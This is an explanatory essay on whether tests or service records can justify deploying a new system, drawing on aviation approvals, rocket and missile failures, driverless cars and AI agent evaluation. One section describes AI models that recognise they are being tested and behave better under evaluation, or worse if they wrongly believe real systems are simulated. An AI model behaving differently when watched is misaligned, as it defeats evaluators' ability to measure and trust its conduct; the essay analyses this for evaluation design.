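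The system's accuracy was largely unchanged in the new setting. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The earlier test had predicted the system's accuracy but not how many patients would get a result.

A more recent study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this is a lasting feature of the system. By then, the system had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. In a random sample of 4,537, it detected 97.0% of severe cases among the photographs it could assess, and clinics referred all the severe cases to a specialist. But it couldn't assess 20.9% of the photographs, while human specialists found only 13.1% unusable.

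The system rejected photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. Using the same formula as for the two wards, it would reject about 29% of photographs in a clinic where four fifths of the patients were over 60, if nothing else differed. The manager should therefore ask whether the cart's 3,000 trials include those in which it gave up and called for a porter. A cart that gives up often may never reach the wrong patient, but it would still leave a lot of work for the porters.

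### Track records that did not carry over

Two well-known failures suggest that experience applies no better to unfamiliar settings than test results do, which would weaken the thesis that trust has to come from experience.

In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance units ran software from an older rocket, Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. One routine converted a figure related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. The figure stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster, so the figure went over the limit and the active unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

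The routine did nothing useful after Ariane 5 had left the ground. According to the official inquiry, engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and such a test could have exposed a fault that years of successful Ariane 4 flights had not.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used the Patriot missile system, which was designed mainly to shoot down aircraft, against ballistic missiles. It reportedly succeeded against most of those it engaged, but it failed to engage one that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found that an error in the system's timekeeping grew the longer the system ran. The designers had expected crews to run it for a few hours at a time, but the one at Dhahran had been on for about 100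 hours. Short runs, however many went well, could not have shown how the system would behave after 100 hours.

*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, describes how the Patriot missile system performed in the Iraq War of 2003. Before the war, the army had tested it against aircraft with a few live interceptions, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that had not appeared in any test. The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft that it had misclassified as missiles, killing three people.

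The crews had the time and the means to stop both launches, but their training had taught them to trust the system. According to the article, earlier successes had contributed to this overconfidence. Those successes showed that the Patriot could hit missiles, but not whether it would avoid firing on friendly aircraft. There was some relevant evidence in reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but the army and its main contractor continued to praise the system's success.

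Experience is therefore as tied to its setting as tests are. If the cart had ten clean years at a hospital where patients rarely change beds, the manager would have a track record but would still face the problem in the first table. The same problem arose with Mutlu and Forlizzi's delivery robot within a single hospital.

### Systems that change where they stand

A setting can also become unfamiliar without anyone moving the system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews for faults such as long pauses, interruptions and frozen pictures.

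The agent became more reliable over the period, but its reliability also changed between the firm's recorded updates. The company that supplies the underlying model can change it without renaming it, the firm can change settings that its main records don't cover, and the applicants change too. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's current reliability was as large as the biggest difference they had seen around an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, but it suggests that an evaluation of this agent, or a record of its past use, was going out of date within weeks.

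They also found that the scoring standard had changed. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined, the average scores stopped rising, although the agent was still getting better. A hospital could misread its incident file in the same way. If a more conscientious ward sister starts reporting every misdelivery, the cart's record will get worse even though it is performing as well as before.

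### Partial credit after a change

One response to a change is to discard all the old evidence. According to Salako and colleagues, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence should still count, though it is hard to decide how much.

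*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it using conservative Bayesian inference, the same worst-case reasoning that gave the manager her bounds. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The vehicle and the roads are the same, but the proportions of rain, darkness and heavy traffic change. The paper divides driving into scenarios, such as the approach to a junction and what follows, and classifies 14% of the winter scenarios as adverse, compared with 9% of the summer ones.

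The assessor has to state three beliefs. In the example, she is:

- 80% sure that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios;
- 80% sure of the same figure for summer;
- 90% sure that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

She wants to be confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The method takes every set of probabilities consistent with her three beliefs, updates each one with the failure-free scenarios from both seasons, and uses the lowest resulting confidence.

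A long winter without failures makes a high failure probability in winter unlikely, and an assessor who believes summer is no worse can conclude that a high failure probability in summer is unlikely too. If the assessor already has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios can take the place of about 120 summer ones.

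That exchange rate is not fixed, because the benefit of more winter driving levels off. The assessor still has a 10% doubt that summer is no worse, and driving in winter can't settle it. The manager faced the same limit when she considered paying for 27,000 more trials at the maker's site. Scenarios in the new setting address the doubt directly, and in the example they contribute most to the assessor's confidence.

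The method would suit moving the cart from a busy surgical ward to a quieter one where patients rarely change beds. The hospital could take partial credit for the cart's clean deliveries on the surgical ward. It could not do so if the cart moved the other way, because nobody would have grounds for 90% confidence that the busier ward was no worse.

The calculation therefore does not protect against a mistaken belief about the new setting. The engineers who kept the Ariane 4 software presumably thought it would work at least as well on Ariane 5, and if they had put 90% or 99% into such a formula, they would have got a reassuring answer. The 90% in the driving example is also a judgement. The lower share of adverse scenarios, 9% compared with 14%, supports it, but the method does not derive the 90% from those figures.

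So far Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have applied the method only to a change of surroundings, leaving software updates for later work. Salako and colleagues discuss updates that repair known faults. A repaired system is probably better than the old one, whatever the old one's failure probability was, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues therefore suggest basing the assessor's confidence on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. They also found that two similar-looking ways of writing down "the new version is no worse" can support substantially different conclusions, which someone arguing only in words might miss.

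This is easier if the old record includes the conditions at the time. Salako and Muhammad describe logs in which each decision by a vehicle's safety software is labeled with the software version and the driving conditions, so an assessor can pick out the part of the record that matches the intended use. If the hospital recorded whether each patient had moved since the pharmacy loaded the cart, the next hospital could recalculate the failure probability for its own wards instead of taking the overall figure.

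### AI models that may recognise a test

An AI model may be harder to test than the cart. If it can detect signs that it is being evaluated, it may act differently, like the employee who behaves well when supervised.

The arithmetic of the two wards shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and in 10% of the others. If it treats 90% of the tasks in an evaluation as tests, the evaluators will find misbehaviour in 1.9% of them. If it treats only 10% of its real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in 9.1% of them. The evaluators would underestimate misbehaviour by a factor of nearly five, even if their tasks matched the real ones in every other respect. These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure, even inside a company, because that would require tests that the model does not recognise.

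A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, but the same belief could also make it behave worse. Suppose the instructions for a security test state that every computer the model can reach is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. If the model believes the instructions, it might break into a real company's systems that it would have left alone had it known they were real.

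So a tester who sees signs that a model suspects it is being tested can't simply assume that the true failure probability is higher than the measured one and correct for it. Real use has an advantage here because its tasks have the cues that real tasks have. The cart's dummy deliveries could reproduce those cues, but an AI model's evaluation may not. Even in real use, a model may mistake some tasks for tests, and its record will include what it did in those cases.

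## How new systems are approved without a service record

Regulators in several industries have had to decide what to accept when a new machine has no track record. The best-documented case is the approval of twin-engine airliners for long routes over water. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required experience in service, then approved an aircraft without any, and some years later published an account of the results.

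### Airliners that had to earn their routes

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the crew must rely on the other to reach an airport. U.S. airlines therefore could not normally fly these aircraft more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency relaxed this limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met its conditions.

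The main condition was a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally had to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in service, counting an hour's flight on two engines as two. The FAA would then approve 120 minutes if engines had shut down at most about 0.05 times per 1,000 engine-hours. For 180 minutes the target was 0.02, or one shutdown in 50,000 hours, and the aircraft first had to fly for a year under the 120-minute limit. An engine that just met the stricter target would shut down about five times in 250,000 hours, so the FAA had enough data for a rough estimate of the rate. Engineers also had to find the cause of each shutdown and a remedy for it.

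Airlines also normally had to operate the aircraft for a year before making 120-minute flights, and make those for another year before moving to 180-minute flights. Deployment was therefore staged, with ordinary routes near airports providing the evidence for riskier ones.

### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted its new 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency acknowledged that airlines had generally needed a period of real service to find problems that certification had missed. It nevertheless decided that five requirements could together take the place of that service:

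- Boeing had to design the engines and their installation to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that an aircraft could fly on safely after one.
- It had to identify what had caused shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft, and show that the 777 would not repeat them.
- For each type of engine, one engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and one aircraft had to make at least 1,000 real flights in the manner of an airline. A well-used engine had to be on the aircraft for at least 500 of them.
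- Failures during the flight tests had to be of about the same kind and frequency as those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to track and correct problems throughout development and for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft had appeared by then. It did not claim that the tests could measure the shutdown rate, and it agreed with an objection from the public consultation that the required reliability was too high for a test programme to demonstrate statistically.

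The 1,000 flights fell far short of the roughly 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown needed to support a rate of 0.02 at a 95% confidence level. Only 91 of them lasted two hours or more, so all 1,000 together can have supplied only a few thousand engine-hours. If the total was 4,000, an engine with ten times the target shutdown rate would still have had about a 45% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown.

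For the 777, the FAA instead relied on the argument that new engines mostly failed because of mistakes in design or manufacture, not random breakdowns, and that sufficiently thorough testing could expose those mistakes. Aircraft that had shown few design problems during certification had also generally shown few in service. The FAA therefore had reasons to expect a good engine, and the tests could have shown that those reasons were wrong.

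Some of those consulted were not persuaded. One proposed allowing 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology or 50,000 for new technology. Another said that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes when it entered service. In reply, the FAA cited the Airbus A320. Its shutdown rate four months after entering service was 0.14, seven times the target, because the fleet had flown so little. It had only two shutdowns in its first two years. The FAA's point about the 0.14 is fair, but so few flying hours are also weak evidence that an engine is good.

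On 30 May 1995, a week before the first commercial flights of the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines, the FAA approved it to fly routes more than 120 minutes from an airport, according to FlightGlobal. European authorities were then set to allow only 120 minutes. The journalist Guy Norris reported that the tests had included in-flight engine shutdowns, a three-hour flight on one engine and 90 flights that simulated United Airlines' operations.

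### What the tests had missed

In *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the 777's requirements, the FAA reviewed the aircraft's record. It compared the 777 with the 737 Next Generation, a smaller aircraft that Boeing had put through much of the same programme, but without the 1,000 flights.

| Aircraft and engine | Approval | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
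| 777, Pratt & Whitney | 180 minutes, May 1995 | 0.018 (October 1996) | 0.02 |
| 777, General Electric | 180 minutes, October 1996 | 0.021 (July 1998) | 0.02 |
| 777, Rolls-Royce | 180 minutes, October 1996 | 0.016 (December 1997) | 0.02 |
| 737 Next Generation | 120 minutes, about a year after entering service | 0.085 (June 1998, before approval) | 0.05 |

None of the three Boeing 777 engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least a year after entering service. But significant design faults were found in all three after approval, and the FAA worried for a time that its new process had failed. Some faults might have caused shutdowns if mechanics had not happened to find them while doing other work. Shutdown rates stayed low partly because Boeing, the engine makers and regulators dealt with the faults quickly.

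Most of these early faults could have been found before passenger service began. When engineers took apart the engines from the 3,000-cycle tests, they recorded conditions that later led to shutdowns and diversions in service, but mistook them for minor deviations from normal. Other problems had nothing to do with the design. One crew shut down an engine because somebody had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade.

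The 737's test results were comparable to the 777's. The FAA agreed to consider approval after only 15,000 engine-hours in service, and the fleet reached that total in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first shutdown occurred on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. Engines failing at the peak rate, reached in June, would have about a 28% chance of completing 15,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, so the fleet's early record was very weak evidence of reliability. By the time the FAA gave its approval, the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

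The first shutdown came after roughly 30,000 engine-hours, and the FAA concluded that 1,000 test flights would not have been more likely to reveal the faults. It still considered the five requirements an acceptable substitute for service, but it now admitted that design and testing "do not assure a level of reliability" equal to one based on service. Problem tracking had to catch the faults that design and testing missed. This is harder when a fleet grows quickly, and on the 737 new shutdowns had occurred faster than engineers could correct the known faults.

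The proposal had called for 1,000 flights and a thorough inspection of the engines after testing. The agency's amended *Special Conditions* (2003) replaced the flights with a demonstration that the aircraft could cope with long-range conditions.

Long-range flights by twin-engine aircraft rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its level in the 1980s. Under the 2007 rule, makers can use service experience, the more demanding tests or a combination of the two. Airlines, however, must still fly 240-minute routes for a year before starting 330-minute ones, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

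The FAA can also take permission back. In 2018 Rolls-Royce reported that if one engine failed on certain Boeing 787s, the other might fail too after running for a long time at high thrust. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then limited how far these aircraft could fly from an airport where they could land. For some of them, the limit fell from 330 minutes of flying time to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

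### Process, independent checks and past use

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a set of guidelines for airliner software. Developers who follow it show how carefully they built the software, but they don't estimate how often it will fail. They must meet 71 objectives if a failure could cause the loss of an aircraft, and 26 if it could cause only minor trouble. They have to trace each requirement through to the code and the tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

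When a system has no service record, its approval relies on disciplined development instead. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has established how much reliability this discipline provides. If a fault appears in service, the authorities can order a correction, as they do for engines.

British nuclear regulators also require an independent check of computer systems that protect a reactor. The operator must first demonstrate "production excellence", which means good practice from the specification to the final tests. It must also arrange independent confidence-building measures, in which people with no connection to the supplier examine the finished product and how the supplier made it. They may analyse the code or run the system through thousands of simulated emergencies. If the medicine cart's manager followed this approach, she would read the maker's development records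 and then pay another laboratory to try to make the cart fail. Reactor operators must continue to review safety once the plant is running, and a separate backup limits the damage if both rounds of checking missed something.

Engineers can instead argue that a component already in use is "proven in use" under the industrial standard IEC 61508 or its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262. The strictest level in IEC 61508 for equipment that operates continuously requires less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without a failure. For the most critical car components, ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, at only 70% confidence. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than three years to accumulate that many hours.

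This route gives formal credit for a track record, and no amount of testing can replace one. The assessor needs only the records, not first-hand experience. But the route is closed to a component that nobody has used, so someone has to approve the first million cars on other grounds. The operator must also keep recording failures afterwards, or the next applicant will have no records to cite.

### Driverless cars

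California approves driverless cars in steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which treats free pilot services separately from paid ones.

In 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers requires roughly 4 million injury-free miles, 80 times as many. The proposed minimum could therefore expose a bad system but not establish that a system is safe, so the approver has to rely mainly on the company's account of its design and testing, and on starting with few cars in a limited area.

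Statistical evidence of safety comes after approval. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, studied the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected of human drivers over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own staff made the comparison, and human crashes are harder to count because drivers do not report them all, but it would be hard to attribute differences that large to these problems alone. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, still less than half of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Waymo's cars drove nearly all of this distance after regulators had allowed them on the road without drivers.

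Monitoring works only if the regulator learns what happened. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. One of its stated reasons was that the company had misrepresented safety information.

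### Space systems and their operators

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for spacecraft, rates a system that makes its own decisions on two separate nine-level scales, one for technical readiness and one for trust. Unlike the schemes above, it requires that the people who will work with the system be ready to depend on it.

As a system moves up the trust scale, more people must find its performance acceptable and understandable. The designer judges it at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, and an operator at level 5, in a simulation. Operators then evaluate it directly, first in a relevant environment (level 6) and then in the operational one (level 7). Level 8 adds varied conditions, including some known to cause errors, and level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept the system. If a system has high trust but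 low readiness, people are overconfident in it.

The scale comes close to the thesis that trust has to come from experience, since nobody can reach its upper levels by reading test results. But an operator can reach level 5 before the system has flown. Hobbs and colleagues also describe ways to get realistic experience without the full risk:

- The system can decide what it would do and leave people to compare the decision with their own, without carrying it out.
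- A real spacecraft can practise docking with one that exists only in a computer on the ground.
- Two real spacecraft can manoeuvre 50 kilometres apart while their software treats the distance as one kilometre.

A hospital could use the first method by having the cart display which drawer it would open while a nurse opens the drawer with a key.

The top level of technical readiness requires a track record of successful missions for several programmes, and people must keep watching the system for anomalies. The trust scale, however, measures acceptance, and operators can accept a system with a rare fault that none of them has seen. Hobbs and colleagues expected the criteria to need more research.

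### AI agents

AI agents have no equivalent of the FAA, so the organisations that use them mostly set their own standards. They can measure outcomes in use, but the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described three other approaches.

Some people relied on engineering discipline, including staged tests and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers once gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its test cycle. It went off course in a controlled trial and triggered its emergency stop. An architect of driver-assistance systems said that methods for building such assurance were several steps behind deployment.

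Other interviewees took a statistical view and accepted a system if its results stayed within an agreed margin. They then had to watch for drift, and customers struggled to say what margin they wanted. A third group relied on safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. At one government agency, for example, the AI never receives citizens' real personal data. Containment like this limits the harm a bad output can cause, but it is expensive to build. The researchers chose the 18 senior interviewees for variety, so the study shows the range of practice but not how common each approach is.

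The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes "validated deployment" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, the tests and release criteria should depend on how much the agent can do, how independently it acts and how sensitive its work is. Developers build the tests, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic settings. The organisation that deploys it decides how much autonomy to grant at first and what would justify changing that later. Amazon's cloud business, for example, advises that agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security incident.

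The principle has the same structure as the approval of long-range flights, but it includes no figure like 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, so two companies could both follow it and release agents with very different failure probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also say that approval cannot be a single decision, because an agent that keeps information and takes in new inputs may stop behaving as it did when testers approved it.

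Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, supply a method for setting and checking a figure. They evaluate the agent together with the people who review its work, on one stated task. In their example, an agent reads a hospital patient's records and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how sure it is. If the stated figure is above a threshold, the organisation accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The proportion of cases that end correctly is

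$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right. If the agent handles 70% of cases alone and is right on 80% of them, and clinicians are right on 95% of the rest, the combined figure is 84.5%.

The evaluators choose the cheapest threshold that meets a target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on a set of unused cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower bound on *R*, at a chosen confidence level, reaches the target. If it fails, they cannot adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases.

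Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 cases. One system using GPT-5.4 and another using Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 system needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while the Sonnet 5 system needed them to review 29.6%. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in how much clinician review the systems needed.

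A target of 76% allows up to about one audit in four to be wrong, which would be unacceptable for delivering medicines. Stricter targets would require far more unused cases, as they did in the cart's trials, and the cases must resemble those the agent will handle in use.

Evaluators using this method can assume a value for the reviewers' accuracy, *a*<sub>h</sub>, if they have not measured it, provided they state the assumption. The reviewers still need to be monitored. If the clinicians in the example above began to agree with the agent out of habit, and were right on only 60% of the cases they reviewed, the combined figure would fall from 84.5% to 74% even if the agent did not change.

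## Whether evaluation alone can justify a first deployment

The FAA let new Boeing 777s fly far from an airport before they had a service record. It relied on tests, but it also required Boeing to keep finding and correcting faults. Whether tests alone could ever be enough depends partly on what people will let the new system do, so it helps to consider the cart at two scales.

In the smaller deployment, the cart serves one ward for a month and makes 20 deliveries a day. A nurse reads every label, porters stand by, and the manager will stop the cart after its first mistake. In the larger deployment, the health ministry puts carts in all 500 of the country's hospitals on the same day. Each hospital makes 200 deliveries a day, ends its old medicine round and tells nurses that they do not need to read the labels.

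The manager's pessimistic estimate, which allowed for a 5% doubt about the maker's claim, was 3.45 wrong deliveries per 1,000. Suppose this estimate applies to every hospital, a nurse who reads labels catches 19 out of 20 wrong packets, and the current medicine round gives 2 packets in 1,000 to the wrong patient despite every check.

| Per month | One supervised ward | Every hospital |
|---|---|---|
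| Deliveries | 600 | 3,000,000 |
| Wrong packets that patients receive now | 1.2 | 6,000 |
| Wrong packets that patients would receive with the cart | 0.1 | 10,350 |

With the same cart and the same estimate, patients on the ward would be safer than they are now, but patients in the country as a whole would be in more danger.

### An argument that tests can be enough

The case for relying on tests goes like this:

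1. A deployment is justified if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, given all the evidence.
2. Test results are evidence of both benefit and harm.
3. Some test results are strong enough to show that the expected benefit is greater.
4. So test results alone can justify some first deployments.

Hardly anyone would deny that tests are evidence. How strong they have to be depends on what is at stake. Call the cart good if it makes 1 mistake in 1,000 deliveries and bad if it makes 1 in 20. If nobody reads labels, a good cart would spare patients 1 wrong packet per 1,000 compared with the present round, and a bad one would add 48. Let *p* be the probability that the cart is good, *B* the saving if it is, and *H* the added harm if it is bad. The expected benefit is greater when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

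$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If nurses don't read the labels, deployment is justified only if *p*, the manager's confidence that the cart is good, is above 48/49, or about 98%, and she is only 95% sure. If nurses do read them, a good cart spares patients 1.95 wrong packets per 1,000 and a bad one adds 0.5, so she needs to be just over 20% sure.

More tests might get her to the higher standard, depending on where they take place. Even 27,000 more trials without a mistake at the maker's site would leave her estimate above the present round's 2 mistakes per 1,000, but 20 deliveries without a mistake on her own wards would bring it below. Those 20 could be dummy deliveries, which count as evaluation because no patient depends on them. So some tests are probably strong enough for this cart in this hospital.

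It is much harder to argue that evaluation alone justifies a first deployment when testers can't enter or describe the setting. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who simulates 10 billion miles of driving, bases the simulations on 100 million miles of recorded data, and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. Even if nothing goes wrong in testing, the recordings will have missed many rare events. For example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that each happen about once in 100 million miles. About 370 of them will not appear in the recordings, but the cars will meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. The developer's belief that the cars were safe, as far as anyone knew, would be reasonable but poorly supported.

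People can also overrate tests in a setting they understand. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) judged controllers that had learned to land by two measures: their share of successful test landings, and the probability that their true success rate met the requirement. The controllers looked readier for use by the first measure than by the second. If the requirement is 95%, a controller that lands successfully in 96 of 100 tests seems to pass, but one with a true success rate of 94% would do at least that well about 28% of the time.

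The premise that a deployment is justified whenever the expected benefit is greater is also questionable. Suppose the present round made 5 mistakes per 1,000 instead of 2. The country would then have 15,000 wrong packets a month, and the ministry could expect the cart to reduce them to 10,350 even without label reading. But that average combines a 95% chance of 3,000 with a 5% chance of 150,000. A minister could reasonably refuse a 5% chance of ten times as many mistakes as now, especially if a month of smaller trials would nearly eliminate that risk.

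The premise also ignores who bears the harm. Suppose again that the present round makes 2 mistakes per 1,000, and that the ministry ran the month on one ward without label reading, just to find out whether the cart was good. The ward's patients would receive, on average, about 0.9 more wrong packets than they do now. If the cart turned out to be good, the country could have 3,000 fewer every month. The total is overwhelmingly favourable, but the ward's patients take all the extra risk, and most of them will have gone home before anybody benefits. If nobody asked them, it isn't obvious that a good total makes this acceptable. The sufficiency argument therefore needs a further premise, either that the people at risk have agreed or that the terms are fair to them without their agreement.

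### The cost of a mistake

The difference between needing to be 98% sure and 20% sure illustrates a point Rudner (1953) made in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

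Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Wrongly rejecting one can also cause harm. If the manager insisted on being 99.9% sure before she used a cart that was good, patients would keep getting wrong packets because of errors the cart would have prevented.

One objection is that testers can leave these judgements to others, with the laboratory reporting how probable it is that the cart is good and the manager deciding whether that is enough. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which again requires judging that the evidence is strong enough. This may not follow, because a tester can state a probability without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion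 for scientists who advise policy makers. She appeals to the form in which they have to communicate their results and to the difference between private and public decisions.

A stronger reply is that value judgements affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides. Among the 50 rats on the middle dose, they counted 20 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The standards for classifying tumours had changed by 1990, but the seven experts who applied the new ones still disagreed and had to vote. Counting every borderline case as a tumour may cause needless regulation, while counting none may leave the public exposed. The lower count in 1990 led Maine to relax its rules.

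The cart's tester had to make similar decisions. Suppose that in three of the 3,000 trials the cart opened the wrong drawer but closed it before anyone took the packet. Counting these trials as successes gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, while counting them as failures raises the bound to about 1 in 390. The manager can't apply her own view of how much such errors matter unless she knows about them. She should ask for the borderline cases as well as the total, particularly when the tester works for the maker.

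### An argument that only use can justify use

Some people think that no evaluation is good enough, for this reason:

1. Only real use samples the conditions in which a system will work.
2. A deployment is justified only if there is evidence from such a sample.
3. So evaluation can never justify a deployment.

The claim that only actual use can test a system in real conditions is false for the cart, which can make dummy deliveries on the manager's wards before any patient depends on it. The claim is more plausible for weapons, since nobody can stage a realistic war, but even there testers can do better than a computer model. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, warns that relying only on simulation for weapons that use AI could be catastrophic, because real-world testing of self-driving cars has been essential for uncovering hidden failures. But she proposes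 that governments invest in physical test ranges, and testing on a range is still evaluation.

Evidence from other settings can count if there is reason to think the new setting is no harder, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed with winter and summer driving. Requiring a sample from the exact deployment conditions is therefore also too strict.

The most serious objection to requiring evidence from use is that nobody could ever justify a first deployment, because the evidence can only come from deploying the system. Koopman and Wagner call this a "cyclic dependency". One hospital could wait for another to try the cart, but they cannot all wait. If the first hospital was wrong to go ahead, all the later ones would be relying on evidence produced by its mistake. And because conditions differ between hospitals, a strict reading of the requirement would make the first use in each of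 them unjustified.

Defenders can reply that a small, reversible first use needs less evidence than a large one. Bishop and colleagues quantify this idea with their confidence horizon. The reply is sensible, but defenders who make it must give up the conclusion that evaluation can never justify a deployment. A month on one ward is still a deployment, and the manager has to approve it without a track record. Koopman and Wagner accept that even a pilot program for self-driving cars requires deciding that the cars are expected to be safe enough at that scale.

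Another problem with the reply is that a smaller deployment doesn't by itself lower the confidence required. Moving from ten wards to one cuts both the expected harm and the expected benefit by nine tenths, so the manager still has to be 98% sure if nobody reads the labels. Supervision lowers the standard because it removes most of the harm. Being able to stop the deployment also matters, because a month of 600 deliveries will almost certainly expose a cart that fails once in 20. The month is less likely to expose rarer faults. A cart that fails once in 400 deliveries has about a 22% chance of getting through it without a mistake.

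Some first uses can't be small. Engineers can test a rocket's engines on the ground and fly it first without a crew, but that flight still requires launching a whole rocket, and they can't call it back. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as success would do good, the formula requires them to be 99.9999% sure. The chance of an error in the analysis itself is probably larger than the one in a million this allows. Experience can't help, because nobody would be able to learn from the failure. If the analysis can't be made that reliable, the remaining choices are to redesign the project so that it can proceed in smaller steps or to abandon it.

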